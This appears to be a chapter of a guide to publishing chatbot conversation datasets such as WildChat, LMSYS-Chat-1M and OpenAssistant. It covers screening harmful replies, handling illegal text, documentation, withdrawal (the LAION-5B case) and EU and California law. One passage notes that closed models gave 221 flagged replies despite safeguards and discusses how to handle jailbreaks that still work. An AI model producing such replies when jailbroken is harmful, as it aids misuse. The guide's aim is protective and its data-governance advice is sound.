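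The better argument for wide access is that nobody can predict which questions outsiders will ask. Other groups now test their moderation tools on ToxicChat, the labelled chats from LMSYS. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied what people read and write with chatbots and found that 10% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release were sexually explicit. They point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content. News outlets had already reported that people use chatbots this way, but the logs let outsiders examine the conversations directly.

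Chat logs are better evidence that a use exists than of how common it is. Fiction made up 34% of the English conversations in WildChat, but 2% of the users who asked for it produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. WildChat also didn't require accounts, which probably attracted people who didn't want their requests linked to their names.

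Whether the text helps someone do harm depends on what it adds to what they can already get. Zheng and colleagues break down the flagged replies for seven models in LMSYS-Chat-1M:

- Four open models account for 22,349 conversations with a flagged reply. Anyone who wants such text can run a similar model at home and ask for more.
- Three closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 2, account for 221. These matter more, because the companies had tried to block such replies.

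At two minutes each, one person could read those 221 conversations in about seven hours. Most are probably erotica. The publisher would also need to search separately for conversations that help with fraud and other crimes the moderation tool's categories don't cover.

For each risky reply, a publisher can check whether people could get the same help from a search engine or a freely available model. If they could, tagging the reply is usually enough. If the reply provides new help with serious harm, the publisher should remove it from every version of the dataset, because restricting access is too weak a safeguard. If a jailbreak still works on a current model, the publisher should report it to that model's developer first and can release it after the developer has had time to respond.

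Jailbreaks become less useful as developers block them, so a publisher can plan to release some harmful prompts later. The publisher shouldn't assume that waiting also makes personal stories safer, because private details become more dangerous as tools for identifying people improve. Publishers of new logs also can't assume that these add as little risk as the 2023 logs did, because today's models can give much more capable help with a crime.

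### Text that is illegal to hold or share

Tagging illegal material or restricting access to it does not make it legal to share. In some cases, keeping a private research copy is also illegal, depending on the country. Canada's criminal law on child sexual abuse material can cover written text. The equivalent federal definition in the United States covers images, but American obscenity law can still apply to writing. In the UK, collecting information useful to terrorists can be a crime unless the collector has a reasonable excuse, such as academic research.

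A publisher therefore needs a procedure before anyone starts screening:

1. Stop copying the file and restrict access to it as soon as someone suspects illegal content.
2. Ask a lawyer, the police or the national reporting hotline what to do with it. Some organisations have to report it and preserve evidence, so deleting it at once may be a mistake.
3. Remove it from every version, including backups and samples, when the authorities allow this.
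4. Record only the number of items, the category and the date in the public documentation.

Stolen passwords and live access tokens need urgent action as well. The publisher should tell the service that issued them, because deleting them from the dataset doesn't stop someone who already has a copy from using them.

### What the documentation should record

A datasheet contains answers to a standard list of questions about a dataset. A data card is a shorter version, usually on the download page. A stranger should be able to learn from either document what the dataset is for, how the project collected it, what contributors agreed to, who the annotators were, how the project screened the text, which harms remain, which uses are unsuitable and whom to contact.

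Publishers leave the entry on screening too vague to use more often than any other entry. A developer can learn almost nothing from "We filtered toxic content." A good entry gives the tool and its version, the date, the threshold, the unit screened, the languages and an estimate of the errors. For example: "In March, we ran [tool and version] on all user turns and removed those scoring above 0.5. People then read 1,400 turns, from which we estimate that the tool found 86% of harmful turns (95% confidence interval 73% to 94%). We did not test it on Chinese."

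Warnings about unsuitable uses should be equally specific. On its page for HH, Anthropic explains that the preference data are for training reward models and warns against using them for supervised fine-tuning of assistants, because this would probably produce harmful models. The warning is useful because a developer wouldn't guess from the word "preferred" that many of the preferred replies are harmful.

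Here is a short entry for OpenAssistant's second release, based on its page and on the paper about the first release:

| Question | Answer | Is it on the dataset's page? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | supervised fine-tuning and reward models | yes, briefly |
| Collection | volunteers on a website, January to November 2023; 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees | dates and counts only |
| Consent | volunteers knew they were contributing to a public dataset | **left out**; in the paper |
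| Annotators | over 13,500 volunteers for the first release, apparently mostly young men | **left out**; no figures for the second |
| Screening | reviews by volunteers and moderators, plus Detoxify scores | scores yes; **thresholds left out** |
| Error estimates | none | **left out** |
| Known harms | unsafe content may remain | **left out**; in the paper |
| Unsuitable uses | the paper recommends its models for academic research only | **left out** |
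| Withdrawal | no procedure | **left out** |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Contact | email, Discord and GitHub | yes |

The paper's appendix refers readers to the first release's page for documentation, and the second release's page links back to the paper. Someone who downloads the data may never read the paper's warnings.

OpenAssistant describes its main file as free of spam and deleted messages, but its statistics list 4,376 deleted messages among the 135,174. The version that loads by default has the same total, so developers should check the "deleted" field before training. The page also lists 111,448 Detoxify ratings for this file, almost exactly the number of messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Messages in other languages, including 8,615 in Chinese, therefore probably have no scores. OpenAssistant should explain this on the page, because a developer's script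 could treat a missing score as zero.

Documentation also needs updating as users find problems. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, filtering WildChat-4.8M for repeated phrases removed 768,835 of the 1,016,665 remaining English conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period and uses only data from before September 2024. Anyone who trains on the dataset or counts its users needs to know both facts, and the publisher's page is the obvious place for them.

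### Complaints, corrections and withdrawal

Suppose Marta's landlord finds her letter in a public dataset and complains. The publisher should hide the conversation while someone checks the complaint, then remove it from every version, search tool and sample file. Many datasets are on sites, such as Hugging Face, that store a full history of changes, so a row deleted from the newest file can still be available in an older one.

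The publisher should then issue a new version number with a date, a checksum and a short reason, such as "one conversation removed at a person's request", so that researchers can cite the exact version they used. Someone who repeats an old analysis may get slightly different results, but letting people withdraw is more important.

A new version of a dataset can reveal what was removed from an earlier one. WildChat-4.8M shares 758,979 conversations with the earlier million-conversation release, and each conversation has an identifier, so someone with both versions can easily list the ones that disappeared. Some will be missing for ordinary reasons, but others may have been removed at a user's request. Publishers can reduce this risk by grouping removals with routine changes, such as removing duplicates, and by not publishing a list of withdrawn conversations.

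WildChat's makers act on complaints. Gupta and colleagues report that the makers removed more personal details after researchers told them what the first clean-up had missed. Deshmukh and colleagues used a version that leaves out some users who asked to be removed.

These corrections don't automatically reach other people's copies. Gupta and colleagues published a subset of fiction conversations from the first release, along with a website for exploring it, and WildChat's makers can't correct that copy. Deshmukh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, chose a better method. They release only conversation identifiers and their own labels, so users have to fetch the text from the official dataset. If WildChat's makers remove a conversation, new users of the derived dataset can't get it. People who saved the old text still have it, but the number of copies stops growing.

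The best-known withdrawal involved LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. LAION, the German non-profit that published it in 2022, also supported OpenAssistant. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and that outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the whole dataset down. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and other partners.

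About one link in 2.6 million in LAION's dataset led to suspected abuse images. A random sample of a million links would have had a 68% chance of containing none of them, so ordinary spot checks could not have shown that the dataset was clean. LAION's partners could compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so LAION's staff didn't have to look at them. Publishers of chat logs have a harder job, because there is no comparable list of fingerprints for newly written text.

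Re-LAION-5B has roughly 300 million fewer links than the original, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which links are illegal. People with old copies could use the new list to clean them. But developers had already trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of LAION-5B, and users had downloaded those models, which LAION could not recall.

Honest researchers lost access for eight months when LAION withdrew everything, but it was the right decision because LAION didn't know how many other illegal links the list contained. A publisher should decide in advance what would justify withdrawing a dataset and who can order it, even on a weekend. It also needs to say who will answer complaints after the funding ends, since a dataset can stay in use for years after its makers have moved on.

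### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people there, including free services such as a chatbot. Text with the names removed is still covered if someone could reasonably trace it to a person. A publisher that relies on consent must be able to prove it. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, which is a high standard if users consented with one click in a pop-up.

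Marta's landlord never consented, so the publisher needs another legal ground to publish his details. The usual option is legitimate interests, which requires the publisher to weigh the value of publishing against the landlord's interests and lets him object. The rules are stricter for details about health, religion, sex life and a few other subjects.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain situations, such as after they withdraw consent. The publisher normally has one month to respond. If it made the data public and has to erase it, it must also take reasonable steps to inform other organisations using the data of the request. There is an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, but this is hard to argue when the request covers one conversation in a million. A publisher that can't tell which chats belong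 to the person asking doesn't have to collect more data to find out, but it must consider any details that person supplies.

A developer who downloads the data is responsible for its own copy, whatever the dataset's licence allows. The trained model may also fall under the GDPR. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should assess anonymity case by case.

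The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Open-source models are not exempt. The template covers every stage of training and includes public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, along with measures to remove illegal content.

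An open feedback dataset may still not appear by name in the summary. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content, and they can describe the rest in general terms. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains roughly 570 million tokens, because its one million conversations average two turns each and a prompt and its reply together average about 284 tokens. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the dataset would have to be over 500 times larger to reach the 3% threshold. This is a gap in the rules, because a small dataset can strongly affect how an assistant behaves.

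Since January 1, 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers who make generative AI systems available to the public in California, including those released since 2022, to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover matters such as the data's sources, approximate size, collection dates and cleaning, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work.

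The California law also covers developers who substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A small team that fine-tunes an open model on OpenAssistant and puts the result on a public website could therefore have to make a disclosure in California but not have to publish a training summary in the EU.

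| Duty | Dataset's publisher | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for using personal details (GDPR) | yes, for collecting and publishing them | yes, for its own copy and for training |
| Erasure requests (GDPR) | yes, including reasonable steps to tell others | yes, for its copy and possibly the model |
| Summary of training data (EU AI Act) | no | yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
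| Training-data disclosure (California) | no | yes, if the public there can use the system |

An organisation that publishes a dataset and also releases a model trained on it has the duties in both columns. A publisher with no duty to disclose can still help developers by stating on the dataset's page when the data was collected and whether it contains personal information, because developers can't report these details if the page omits them. The rules may change. The European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data in November 2025, and xAI sued to overturn California's law the following month, so publishers and developers should check the current texts before each release.
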